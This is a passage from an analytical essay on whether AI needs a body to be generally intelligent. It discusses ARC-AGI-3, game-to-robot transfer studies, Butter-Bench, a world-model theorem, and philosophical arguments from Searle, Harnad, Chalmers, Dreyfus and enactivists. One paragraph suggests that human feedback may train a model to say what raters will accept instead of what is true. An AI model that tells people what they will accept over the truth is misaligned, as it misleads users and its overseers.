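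François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are open to all users but rejects harnesses designed for the benchmark. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an environment its designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good reason to reject such harnesses, because the model had only one skill and most of the generality was in the people who wrote the harness.

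These results favour the view that a system without a physical body can learn new interactive tasks about as efficiently as people. However, companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles, since the format was public before they released Opus 5 and Astra. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The games also wait for each move, whereas a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 800 metres if a model took a minute to choose its next action. The SIMA Team used a small model for its agent partly for speed.

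### From desktop games to a robot arm

*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether practice in ordinary games makes a model better at controlling robots. In a month, 14 people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games, including screen images, key presses and mouse movements. Collecting a robot data set of similar size had taken 50 people at 13 institutions a year. The researchers also trained a model to infer players' key presses from video alone, and used it to label another 1,055 hours of play from YouTube.

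They trained a small vision-language model on 259 hours of the human recordings, with or without the YouTube videos, and then on robot demonstrations. They trained a control version on the robot demonstrations alone, without the game data. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Test | No game training | Human recordings | Human recordings and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated arm) | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
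| Meta-World (simulated arm) | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| Real arm | 70 | 80 | 80 |

Most of the gain on LIBERO came from long tasks, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. Choi and colleagues emphasize two figures, 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS, but these come from differently trained versions of the model. The YouTube videos improved navigation but reduced the gain in manipulation, perhaps because handling objects requires more precise labels.

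The evidence from the real arm is weak. Each version of the model tried 30 times to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box. The control version succeeded 21 times and the game-trained versions 24 times, a difference that could easily be chance. All of them had also learned from 208 demonstrations on the arm. Training on games may have helped the model learn from those demonstrations, but it didn't replace them.

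In a later study, *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used part of the same recordings. They took a model already designed for controlling robots and trained it on 223 hours of play from 20 games before the usual robot training. On LIBERO, it succeeded in 1,811 of 2,000 attempts, against 1,718 without the games. It did better on 24 of the 40 tasks and worse on 10. It put two mugs on their plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14, but put soup and tomato sauce in a basket in only 24 of 50, down from 42. The game-trained version had also trained for longer, so the games may not account for all of the gain. The researchers did not test a real robot.

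Together, the two studies suggest that playing games teaches a model something that also helps it control robots. They offer little support for the stronger claim that a model needs no robot data, since neither measured how well a game-trained model controls a robot before any robot training.

### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on a real robot, but gave them only high-level control. Robotics companies often use a language model to plan and a second model to turn the plan into movements of joints and grippers. *Butter-Bench* used a wheeled robot simple enough not to need the second model. Ready-made software built the map, avoided obstacles and found routes. The language model chose commands such as driving a certain distance, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map or sending a message.

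The robot's job was to deliver butter. Five tests covered separate parts of this job and a sixth covered the whole, with five attempts at each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its attempts. Gemini ER 1.5, a version with extra training in reasoning for robots, completed 27%. Three people who used the same commands through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance, averaged 95%.

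People steered the same robot with the same commands and nearly always succeeded, so the commands and pictures were good enough for the job. The models used them badly. While looking for the bag with the butter, Claude Opus 4.1 turned too far, turned back twice and gave up because it was lost. In another test, the user had moved from the place marked on the map, and no model noticed and asked where he was. In a third, the robot had to wait until the user confirmed taking the butter. People waited in 67% of attempts and models in 10%.

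Someone who thinks that intelligence requires a body could say that the people succeeded because they had spent their lives moving around rooms. The experiment can't rule this out, since every human operator has that history. Gemini ER 1.5 scored poorly despite its robot training, but that training provides far less physical experience than a childhood does. All the models date from 2025, and the progress on ARC-AGI-3 since then is a reason to expect current models to do better.

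Sharrock and colleagues also found that a model can lack basic information about the machine it controls. One model initially tried to take the wheeled robot down some stairs. It began to avoid stairs after the researchers told it that the robot had wheels, so it got from a sentence what a person learns from having a body. As the researchers point out, though, nobody could list every physical limit of a more complex machine. Even a model that knew to avoid stairs once drove over the edge when it moved closer to photograph them as a warning.

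| System | Robot data it had seen | What it controlled | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | None in its game training | Keys and mouse | Unfamiliar virtual worlds |
| D2E model | Demonstrations, 208 of them from the real arm | The arm's movements | Simulators and a real arm |
| Game-trained robot model of 2026 | Demonstrations, on top of a model designed for robots | The arm's movements | Simulator |
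| Language models delivering butter | No special robot training, except for Gemini ER 1.5 | A choice of high-level commands | Real wheeled robot |

The strongest bodiless candidate would need no robot data, control individual movements, and succeed with a real machine. None of these systems meets all three conditions, so the broad form of premise 5 still lacks an example, although nothing here shows that one is impossible.

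### What a general agent has to know

A system that could operate any machine would have to know a great deal about how the world responds to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this idea in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. If it takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent sees the whole state, the probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other.

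The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ steps in order, such as reaching the bridge and then stopping at the next junction. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that an observer can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

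In the proof, we offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a car that brakes hard on a certain wet bend skids 30% of the time. We ask a perfect driver to brake hard there ten times. Before starting, it must either sound the horn to bet that the car will skid at most $k$ times, or flash the headlights to bet that it will skid more than $k$ times. The chance of at most two skids is 38%, so when $k$ is 2 the driver flashes the headlights. The chance of at most three is 65%, so when $k$ is 3 it sounds the horn. From this switch, we can infer that the probability of a skid is around 0.3. We learn this from the driver's choices alone, so its policy must contain the information.

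Longer goals give better estimates. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error in this example is at most 0.07, and with $n = 10{,}001$ it is at most 0.007. The result requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals about the next moment without any information about the probabilities, so the theorem does not apply to a controller that only keeps to its lane. Richens and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average.

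Two of the theorem's assumptions don't suit driving well, since a camera doesn't show the whole state of the road and many policies choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, though for random policies the failure rate $\delta$ must be below one half. The paper also shows that the theorem holds with a smaller set of goals.

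The theorem challenges Brooks's hope that an agent could use the world as its own model and do without an internal one. An agent that achieves enough different goals contains a model whether or not anyone intended it, though the proof doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan. The result helps the game-to-vehicle argument because it is stated in terms of states, actions and goals, with no reference to a body. It requires a general agent to have information about its environment but doesn't restrict where that information came from.

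However, the agent's model describes the environment in which the agent succeeds, which for a game player is the game. A player that can reach many different goals in the racing game with the harmless wall must contain the information that walls don't slow cars down, and better players may contain it more exactly. That information is false on a real road. General competence in a game therefore guarantees a good model only of the game.

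The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. If braking causes a crash once in 10,000 times, then with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ the formula allows an error of about 0.0015, fifteen times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence while knowing almost nothing about rare accidents, which matter a great deal on a real road.

Moving to a new environment also requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one, as Richens and colleagues point out. In a game where the speedometer always matches the car's speed, a player can reach every goal by knowing that the two go together. In a real car with a broken speedometer, the player also has to know that the speed determines the reading, not the other way round. Nothing in the game required the player to learn this. Training in many varied simulators could help if the speedometer is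 wrong in some of them.

A simulator for a single task needs to reproduce only the properties that matter to that task, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same point about models in general. For driving, engineers can list many of those properties and correct the simulator's wall. But a general intelligence has no single purpose, and a detail irrelevant to driving may be essential for cooking or repairing a roof. Premises 3 and 5 are therefore in tension, because the more tasks premise 5 covers, the more of the world the simulator must reproduce for premise 3 to hold.

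Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent will have to learn some of it by acting, and it can learn only as fast as the world responds. To do this, it needs a way to affect the world and observe the results. A robot would work, but so would remote control of a laboratory, and the agent wouldn't have to keep either one as a permanent body.

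## Whether symbols can have meaning without a body

Suppose a player drives a real car well and has all the information about roads that the theorem on general agents requires. A critic can still say that the player understands nothing, because it only turns numbers into other numbers. On this view, a system understands only if its internal states are linked to the things they stand for, and many people think only a body can provide that link.

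### A driver in the Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that a program can behave intelligently without understanding. Searle directed it at a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story about a man who got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, even though this wasn't in the story.

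Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he follows rules in English for choosing which characters to pass back. He recognizes the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and he is passing back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle has done everything the computer does, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the story either.

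One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This is less decisive than it sounds, because a person can carry out a process without sharing whatever knowledge it contains. For example, someone who works through a chess program's calculations by hand can play a brilliant game without seeing why any move is good. Searle says the Chinese part of the man would know only which squiggle follows which, but this is what the two sides disagree about.

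The "robot reply" is to put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so it can walk around, hammer nails and eat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to a thing partly because of a causal link between them. Nothing in the room links the Chinese word for hamburger to hamburgers, but the robot seems to supply that link.

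Searle replies by imagining that he is still in the room. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he passes out move its legs, but he doesn't know this. The extra symbols don't help him understand any more than he did before.

The game player fits this story closely. The rules are its policy, the incoming symbols are the colour values of a picture, and the outgoing symbols are numbers for steering, throttle and brake. The man in the room didn't know that he was playing a game, and when the engineer moves the cable from the game to the car, he doesn't notice that he is now driving on a motorway.

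### What Searle's answer implies about bodies

This is a problem for anyone who says the player understands nothing because it has no body. If sensors and motors add no understanding, a body made of them can't supply it. Someone who uses the Chinese room against the game player must also use it against a robot that learned everything in the physical world. The robot's learning doesn't change this, because the man in the room could also follow rules for rewriting his rules after every collision.

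Understanding could still require a body. Sensors and motors could be necessary for understanding without being enough, just as water is necessary but not enough for plants to grow. But anyone who claims that sensors and motors are necessary needs another argument, because the Chinese room gives no reason to think so.

Searle thought that the brain's particular biological structure has the causal powers to produce understanding, and that a program captures only the form of the process. Even a program that copied every nerve cell wouldn't understand, since the man could get the same answers, without understanding them, by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. Searle allowed that Martians might think with different materials. He therefore requires the right machinery inside the controller. Dennett's narrator, whose brain is in a vat, has that machinery even when the radio link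 to his body fails.

Searle also grants that a program could behave exactly like someone who understands. He says that if a robot behaved like a person, it would be rational, even irresistible, to credit it with a mind until we learned that it ran on a formal program. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a program to drive badly. The Chinese room bears on general intelligence only if intelligence includes understanding, rather than just the ability to do a wide range of tasks. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave understanding out of their measure of intelligence.

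### From a dictionary to an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked a related question, which was how symbols could mean something in themselves and not just to the people who read them. This is now called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would never find out what any character stands for, because each definition leads only to more characters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that Harnad's question differs from Searle's because it sets aside whether the system understands the symbols, and that Harnad thought the problem could be solved.

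*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes two stages in his solution. A system first forms inner copies of what reaches its sensors, which let it tell one input from another. It then reduces these copies to the features that identify a category. A name for such a category is grounded, and the system can combine grounded names to form other meanings. For example, if a system with a camera has grounded "car", "roof" and "sign", it can learn what "taxi" means from the description "a car with a sign on its roof", even if it has never seen one.

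In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad calls the first kind of grounding direct and the second indirect. He also distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. In one, a machine has to match people only in its use of words. In the other, it also has to match what they can do with their bodies, and its words have to be grounded in those abilities.

The game player meets part of Harnad's requirement without a physical body. It has to tell cars from shadows to brake at the right times, and it does this with pictures from a game.

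Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad's solution is incomplete. Linking the word "car" to an inner picture of a car only links one representation to another, and something still has to make the picture refer to cars. They illustrate this with an imaginary implant that records everything millions of people sense and do from birth. A neural network trained on the recordings to predict what a person will sense and do in the next few seconds would connect "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. But it would have learned only from recordings, as a language model learns only from text, and neither would have touched a ball. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière consider that a difference of degree.

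The grounding problem became prominent again with language models. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn this relation.

In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict how one castaway replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining castaway describes a catapult for coconuts, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that answer. But when a bear chases her and she asks how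 to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story supports the claims that the octopus's messages mean nothing to it and that a sensitive enough test would expose the octopus. The second claim now looks weaker. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that later models often answer such questions plausibly, and they retell the story so that the castaways might never notice. But many later models also learned from pictures or from people's ratings of their answers, so their success doesn't show what a system can do with the form of language alone.

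The octopus also has a body, but it doesn't know what "coconut" means because it has no contact with coconuts. A camera on the beach would help it more than another arm. Chalmers's debate slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), list sensory, bodily and external grounding as different things that symbols might need. The octopus story is an argument for external grounding, but it doesn't show that the link to the outside world has to run through the system's own body.

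### What language conveys without the senses

Experiments can partly answer how much a system can learn about the world from words alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 some colour names with their screen codes, such as [255, 0, 0] for red. GPT-3 then produced good codes for other colour names, although it had been trained only on text. It also learned directions such as left and right in small grids of text characters, and could still apply them when the researchers rotated the grids. A 2023 study compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. The two kinds arranged concepts in similar ways, and the similarity increased with model size.

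Text conveys a lot about how colours and places relate to one another. That alone doesn't make the model's states refer to colours or places, because the same pattern of relations can fit many different things. The same diagram of dots and lines could show the stations of an underground railway or the parts of a radio. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and say that a causal or historical connection must determine what the pattern is about.

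Language conveys some features of concepts better than others. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with language models' ratings. The ratings covered features such as emotional tone, how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, and how much it involves moving the hands, legs or other parts of the body. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less close on sensory features, and least close on movement. The ratings of models also trained on images were closer to people's on visual features.

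The weak result for movement is evidence that text is a poor substitute for having a body. It is limited evidence, though, because rating how much kicking involves the leg is different from being able to kick, and the models are now old. The improvement on visual features also shows that pictures can fill part of the gap without a body. The study doesn't show whether recordings of movement would fill the rest.

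In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that adults born blind were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups were more likely to expect two bananas or two stop signs to have the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had learned why things have the colours they do without seeing any colours. This counts against the idea that every concept must be learned through a particular sense. It is little evidence about a learner without a body, because the blind participants had touch, hearing and a lifetime of movement.

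Chalmers notes that GPT-4 did about equally well on standard exams with and without training on images. He expects a powerful text-only model to do as well as one trained on images if it gets the same information in words. If he is right, a camera is a convenient but replaceable source of information for answering questions.

### Thinkers without senses

Even if everything language models know comes from people with senses, a mind that doesn't depend on such people might be possible. Chalmers argues against the claim that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense at some time. He counts as a sense anything that provides input from the environment, sensory experience or picture-like representations. He includes the body's sense of its own position and movement, so his argument also applies to the view that all thought is based on the body.

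The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a precursor to Chalmers's pure thinker, a floating man who comes into existence fully formed and suspended in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they can't feel one another. Avicenna says the man would be sure that he existed but not that he had limbs. Chalmers doesn't regard him as a perfect example of a pure thinker, because the man could see if someone uncovered his eyes. The case suggests at most that a person can think without using the senses.

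Chalmers goes further and argues from conceivability. We can apparently conceive of a thinker that never had senses, and he holds that what we can conceive of is possible unless something shows otherwise. Science might show otherwise by discovering that all human thinking depends on an underlying process that requires senses. A Martian who reasoned without that process would then be "schminking" rather than thinking. Chalmers replies that if schminking meets all the ordinary conditions for thinking, it is thinking, or is just as good.

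Chalmers's opponents include the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who hold that all human concepts, even mathematical ones, have a sensory basis. Chalmers answers that the evidence favours a mixture of sensory and non-sensory concepts, with abstract concepts such as numbers the least likely to be sensory. He adds that even Barsalou allows that an AI system might have concepts of another kind. Other philosophers think that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers agrees for thoughts about water, but sees no reason to extend this to the thought that two plus two is four.

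A thinker that only does arithmetic would not persuade other critics. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy say that word meaning has to be grounded in perception and action, in both people and AI systems. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun say that language models have no stable body or lasting world, so their common sense is only "skin deep". In response to such claims, Chalmers imagines a pure thinker that can also send and receive language, as signals it neither sees nor hears. After reading that Obama was US president and comes from Hawaii, it could think about Obama much as people think about someone they have only read about, though it would still lack a full grasp of *red*.

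The argument works only if what we are imagining is a thinker. A critic can say that Chalmers has imagined a machine that prints proofs about prime numbers, which leaves open whether the machine thinks about numbers. To answer the thought experiment, people who call a bodiless thinker impossible have to say where the contradiction lies.

The game player has much more contact with its surroundings than a pure thinker, because it receives pictures and acts on what they show. If Chalmers is right about pure thinkers, the lack of a physical body can't prevent the player from thinking, though something else might.

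### Ma and Narayanan's argument

Ma and Narayanan take a middle position, that symbols need grounding in something outside them but that this needn't be physical. By embodiment they mean spatial presence in the physical world. Premise by premise, their argument runs as follows:

1. A system is intelligent if it has motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and the ability to learn from experience.
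2. Motivation requires grounding, because something outside the symbols has to make some states better than others.
3. Prediction does not require grounding. Language models predict text well enough to pass the Turing test.
4. Understanding causes requires acting and observing the results, in a grounded environment with consistent rules.
5. Learning from experience requires a way to rank states, which again needs grounding, and a way to reach better ones. Programs that taught themselves Go show that the second part needs no body.
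6. None of the four properties requires a physical body.

Therefore intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment.

The two parts of this conclusion need different support. The claim that intelligence doesn't require a body follows if the four properties are enough for intelligence and one bodiless system can have them all. Showing that each property can exist without a body isn't enough, because they might not be able to exist together without one. The evidence for each comes from different systems, such as language models for prediction and Go programs for learning. The claim that intelligence requires grounding needs more than this list of properties, because there could be other ways to be intelligent. Ma and Narayanan answer that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions they started from.

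The argument depends heavily on those definitions, which describe intelligence through abilities such as achieving goals, acquiring skills and dealing with an environment. None of them mentions a body, so anyone who thinks that a body is part of intelligence will reject the first premise. One definition mentions understanding complex ideas, and Ma and Narayanan treat this as covered by the properties they have already discussed, but Searle would not accept that.

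Ma and Narayanan respond to the Chinese room by saying that interaction solves the problem, because the agent can change the world and see what happens. This is the robot reply without the physical body, and Searle's answer is the same: to the man in the room, feedback is just more symbols. Ma and Narayanan would need to argue either that the whole system understands or that intelligence doesn't require understanding.

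Their digital agent, which has to earn money online, is meant to combine the four properties. The case for grounding without a body is convincing for some of its symbols. A bank balance is a record in a computer, so if the agent puts a program on sale and its balance goes up, it has dealt with the thing its symbol stands for. But if a customer orders software for scheduling lorries, the agent's knowledge of lorries comes from people who have seen them. It can test whether the software runs, but it needs people's reports to find out whether a lorry fits under a bridge.

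A person also supplies the agent's goal, but Ma and Narayanan's definition allows an uncaring program that follows instructions to be intelligent. A bigger weakness is that they assume the agent would succeed. They say an optimal version could match its human helper at arbitrarily complex tasks, which is what someone who believes in the causal requirement denies. The example describes what a bodiless intelligence might look like but doesn't show that anyone could build one.

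The answer to the objection that digital signals are too coarse to capture a continuous world is stronger. According to the sampling theorem, a signal can be reconstructed exactly if it is sampled at more than twice its highest frequency. If a car wobbles five times a second, more than ten measurements a second capture the wobble, and the player gets twenty pictures a second. But the theorem covers only measured signals, so it doesn't help with the feel of a loose wheel if the car has only a camera.

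Ma and Narayanan also deny that a computer counts as the agent's body, because any other computer could run the same computation and get the same result. The result would be the same, but it could arrive at a different time, as the delayed steering controller showed.

### What the player's "car" state is about

Suppose that when a car appears ahead, a certain pattern of activity occurs in the player's network and makes the player brake. We can call this pattern the "car" state. Before the player has controlled a real vehicle, this state seems to be about cars in the game.

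In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined brains that have always been in vats, with a computer supplying all their experiences. They use the word "tree" as we do, but no real tree has ever affected how they use it. Putnam concluded that their word doesn't refer to real trees, but at most to trees in the simulated scene or to whatever in the computer produces them. By the same reasoning, the player's "car" state is about game cars, whether those are real digital objects or fictions.

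Putnam supposed that the machinery in his story might exist by chance, so that no programmer had ever seen a tree. But game designers have seen cars and copied them, which gives the player an indirect causal link to real ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière use a similar link to argue that a language model's words can refer to things. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. The argument is stronger for a simulator that engineers built to prepare drivers for real roads than for a racing game, which isn't meant to inform anyone about cars.

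According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, most theories of what makes a mental state about something use two kinds of connection between the state and the thing. First, the state has to carry information about the thing, and the system has to use that information. Second, learning or selection has to give the state the function of tracking the thing. Without that function, the state couldn't be mistaken. The table applies both tests to the player's "car" state.

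| Stage | Does the player use it as information about real cars? | Has learning or selection given it the job of tracking real cars? |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the game | No | No, except indirectly through the designers |
| First minute on a real road | Yes | Not yet |
| Engineers keep this player because it brakes for real cars | Yes | Yes, if selection by engineers counts |
| Further training on real roads | Yes | Yes |

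The answer therefore depends on the theory. If using the information is enough, the state becomes about real cars as soon as the player brakes for one. If a history is also required, the change comes later, and may never come if nobody tests or retrains the player. Oddly, the second view implies that during its first minute on the road, the player would mistake every real car for a game car while braking correctly each time.

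We can avoid this by saying that the state perhaps always meant something like "solid object ahead", which applies equally to both worlds, and was never specifically about game cars. Then nothing has to change when the engineer connects the cable. Watching the player drive won't tell us which account is right, because the braking would be the same under all of them.

The player can drive a car well whether or not its "car" state ever comes to be about real cars, since nothing in its policy refers to a game or a car. Chalmers describes two physically identical language users, one on Earth and one on a planet where the stuff called water isn't H₂O. Their words for water refer to different things, although the two users are the same inside. Two copies of the player, one in a game and one in a car, would likewise send the same commands if they received the same pictures.

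What the states are about matters more once the system talks. If it tells a passenger that there is a car ahead, she wants that to be true of the road, not of a game. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that human feedback can connect a language model's statements to the facts in this way. When raters reward true answers and penalise false ones, the model acquires the function of stating facts, and a false statement is a failure to perform it. But raters can only reward what they believe, so the model's function may instead be to say what raters will accept, which differs from the truth when the raters are wrong.

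Goals stated in words raise a similar problem. Suppose a system is told never to hit a pedestrian, but it learned the word "pedestrian" in a game where people who are hit get up and walk away. It might take risks that no human driver would. Engineers could discover this by testing how much room the system leaves when it passes people, without first settling what "pedestrian" refers to for the system. They could then correct it with better examples. For this, the system would need information about real pedestrians, but not necessarily a body.

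## Being in the world and being alive

Engineers can train a driving system to leave pedestrians plenty of room, but the system has nothing to lose if it hits one. Some philosophers think this detachment explains why no computer program will be generally intelligent. In their view, understanding a situation means being involved in it, as a person with a life to lead or at least as an organism that could die. These are the strongest forms of the claim that a body is part of what intelligence is. Most of them would still hold even if a game-playing program drove a real car perfectly.

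### Skills that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who thought neural networks needed humanoid bodies, began criticizing AI in the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation hired him as a consultant. His book *What Computers Can't Do* came out in 1972. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, defends its conclusion against newer kinds of AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

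1. General intelligence depends on skills and background understanding that people can't state as rules.
2. People acquire these by growing up with a body, in a culture, among things that matter to them.
3. Computers have no such life, so they are not in the world.

Therefore computers can't acquire general intelligence.

Fjelland takes an example of unstated skill from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and riding through the curve brings the bicycle upright. If the bicycle leans at an angle $\theta$ and moves at speed $v$, the radius $r$ of the curve that balances it satisfies

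$$\frac{v^2}{r} = g\tan\theta,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres at 18 km/h and about 58 metres at 36 km/h, so doubling the speed makes the curve four times as wide. Cyclists get this right without knowing the formula, and learning it wouldn't make them better cyclists. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought all expertise was like this. Beginners follow rules, but experts mostly don't, and experts who try to put their skill into words usually fall back to a lower level. A program built from rules that experts dictated would therefore never match them.

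This was a serious problem for programs made of hand-written rules, but it is less serious for programs that learn. Fjelland (2024) reports in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a leading AI textbook, suggested Dreyfus's title should have mentioned only rule-based systems that don't learn. The racing drone Swift learned to take gates at speed from rewards rather than hand-written rules, and its developers would find that skill as hard to put into words as a cyclist would find riding.

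Experts at the board game Go can often say no more about a position than that it has "good shape", yet DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Fjelland concedes that AlphaGo handled tacit knowledge, but replies that it did so in an idealized world, very different from the human world Dreyfus had in mind. On a Go board, the rules are exact and nothing off the board matters. His reply is weaker now than it was in 2020, because Swift has since flown through real air and comma.ai's policy has steered on public roads. Both tasks are narrow, but they show that a computer can acquire a skill nobody can write down and use it outside a game. These examples leave open the part of the argument about a world where things matter.

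### Whether a car puts a program in the world

Fjelland gives one fairly concrete reason why being in the world should matter, which is that learning about causes requires intervention. In London around 1850, households supplied by one water company had 315 cholera deaths per 10,000, while those supplied by another had 37. The difference suggested that the water was to blame, but a correlation alone doesn't show what causes what. The physician John Snow intervened by closing a pump he suspected. Fjelland argues that computers can't answer causal questions because, without bodies, they can't intervene like this.

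Connecting the game player to a car answers this objection, at least for anything that steering and braking can affect. The player intervenes whenever it turns the wheel, and it can observe the result without having had a childhood.

A car doesn't supply the other things on Dreyfus's list so easily. Fjelland cites the philosopher Martin Heidegger's view that we have a concept of a hammer or a chair only because we grew up in a culture where people use them. Suppose a passenger on her way to the dentist says that she has left a pan on the stove. A human driver sees that the appointment hardly matters any more and looks for a place to turn round. A program that can only drive would carry on to the dentist, because nothing in its pictures of the road has changed.

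Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, distinguish "efficient task-completion" from "intelligent engagement in activity". They reject the idea that human intelligence is a large collection of separate tools, like a Swiss Army knife, and tie common sense to good judgement about how to act and live. On this view, adding driving to a system's list of skills would bring it no closer to human-level intelligence. But they say a machine's material and inner workings don't matter, provided it can engage in the same sort of intelligent activities as a person. So one can accept their distinction without thinking that the machine needs a body.

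The stove example doesn't show that the driver needs concerns of its own, since knowing about other people's might be enough. Fjelland borrows an example that the writer Theodore Roszak used to show how much understanding depends on context. A skilled psychiatrist listens carefully to his patients, some terrified and some suicidal, but they all get worse. Then we learn that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. Knowing where the patients are explains their condition, which no knowledge of their brain chemistry would have done. Fjelland adds that we can partly understand people in situations so unlike our own because we are in the world too.

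The example shows that context matters, but the reader gets the decisive context from a single sentence, without having been in a camp. Fjelland could reply that the sentence works only because the reader already knows fear and imprisonment from experience. A system that had learned about them from millions of written accounts might still draw the right conclusions about the patients, even if it couldn't know how they felt.

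In 2020, Fjelland supported his claim by asking Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. It answered correctly but called the question dumb, and couldn't say why. Exchanges like this are poor evidence today, because language models handle them easily. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland calls the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 impressive but sees in them the weaknesses that Dreyfus identified fifty years earlier. One of his examples, from a book by Landgrebe and Smith, is knowing how long to pause in a conversation, which differs between a memorial dinner and an argument among Parisian intellectuals. There is no obvious reason why a program couldn't learn this skill from recordings, as other programs have learned to steer.

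Dreyfus and Fjelland describe convincingly how people come to understand human affairs, but they don't show that this is the only way to understand them. Their argument is best read as a causal claim that nobody acquires general intelligence without living a certain kind of life. Connecting a player already trained on simulator games to a real car doesn't test that claim.

### Having something at stake

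Enactivism, a view that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo helped to develop, gives a more basic reason to doubt that programs understand anything. Its standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar molecules would be there without the bacterium, but they are food only because the bacterium needs energy to go on existing. Its need makes some surroundings better and others worse. Enactivists call this "sense-making", and trace it to the self-production that Varela and Maturana took to be the mark of living things. The argument has three premises:

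1. Making sense of one's surroundings means responding to what they mean for oneself.
2. They can mean something only to a system that has something at stake.
3. Only a system that must keep itself in existence has something at stake.

A game-playing AI doesn't keep itself in existence, so it doesn't make sense of anything, however well it plays. If intelligence requires sense-making, the AI isn't intelligent.

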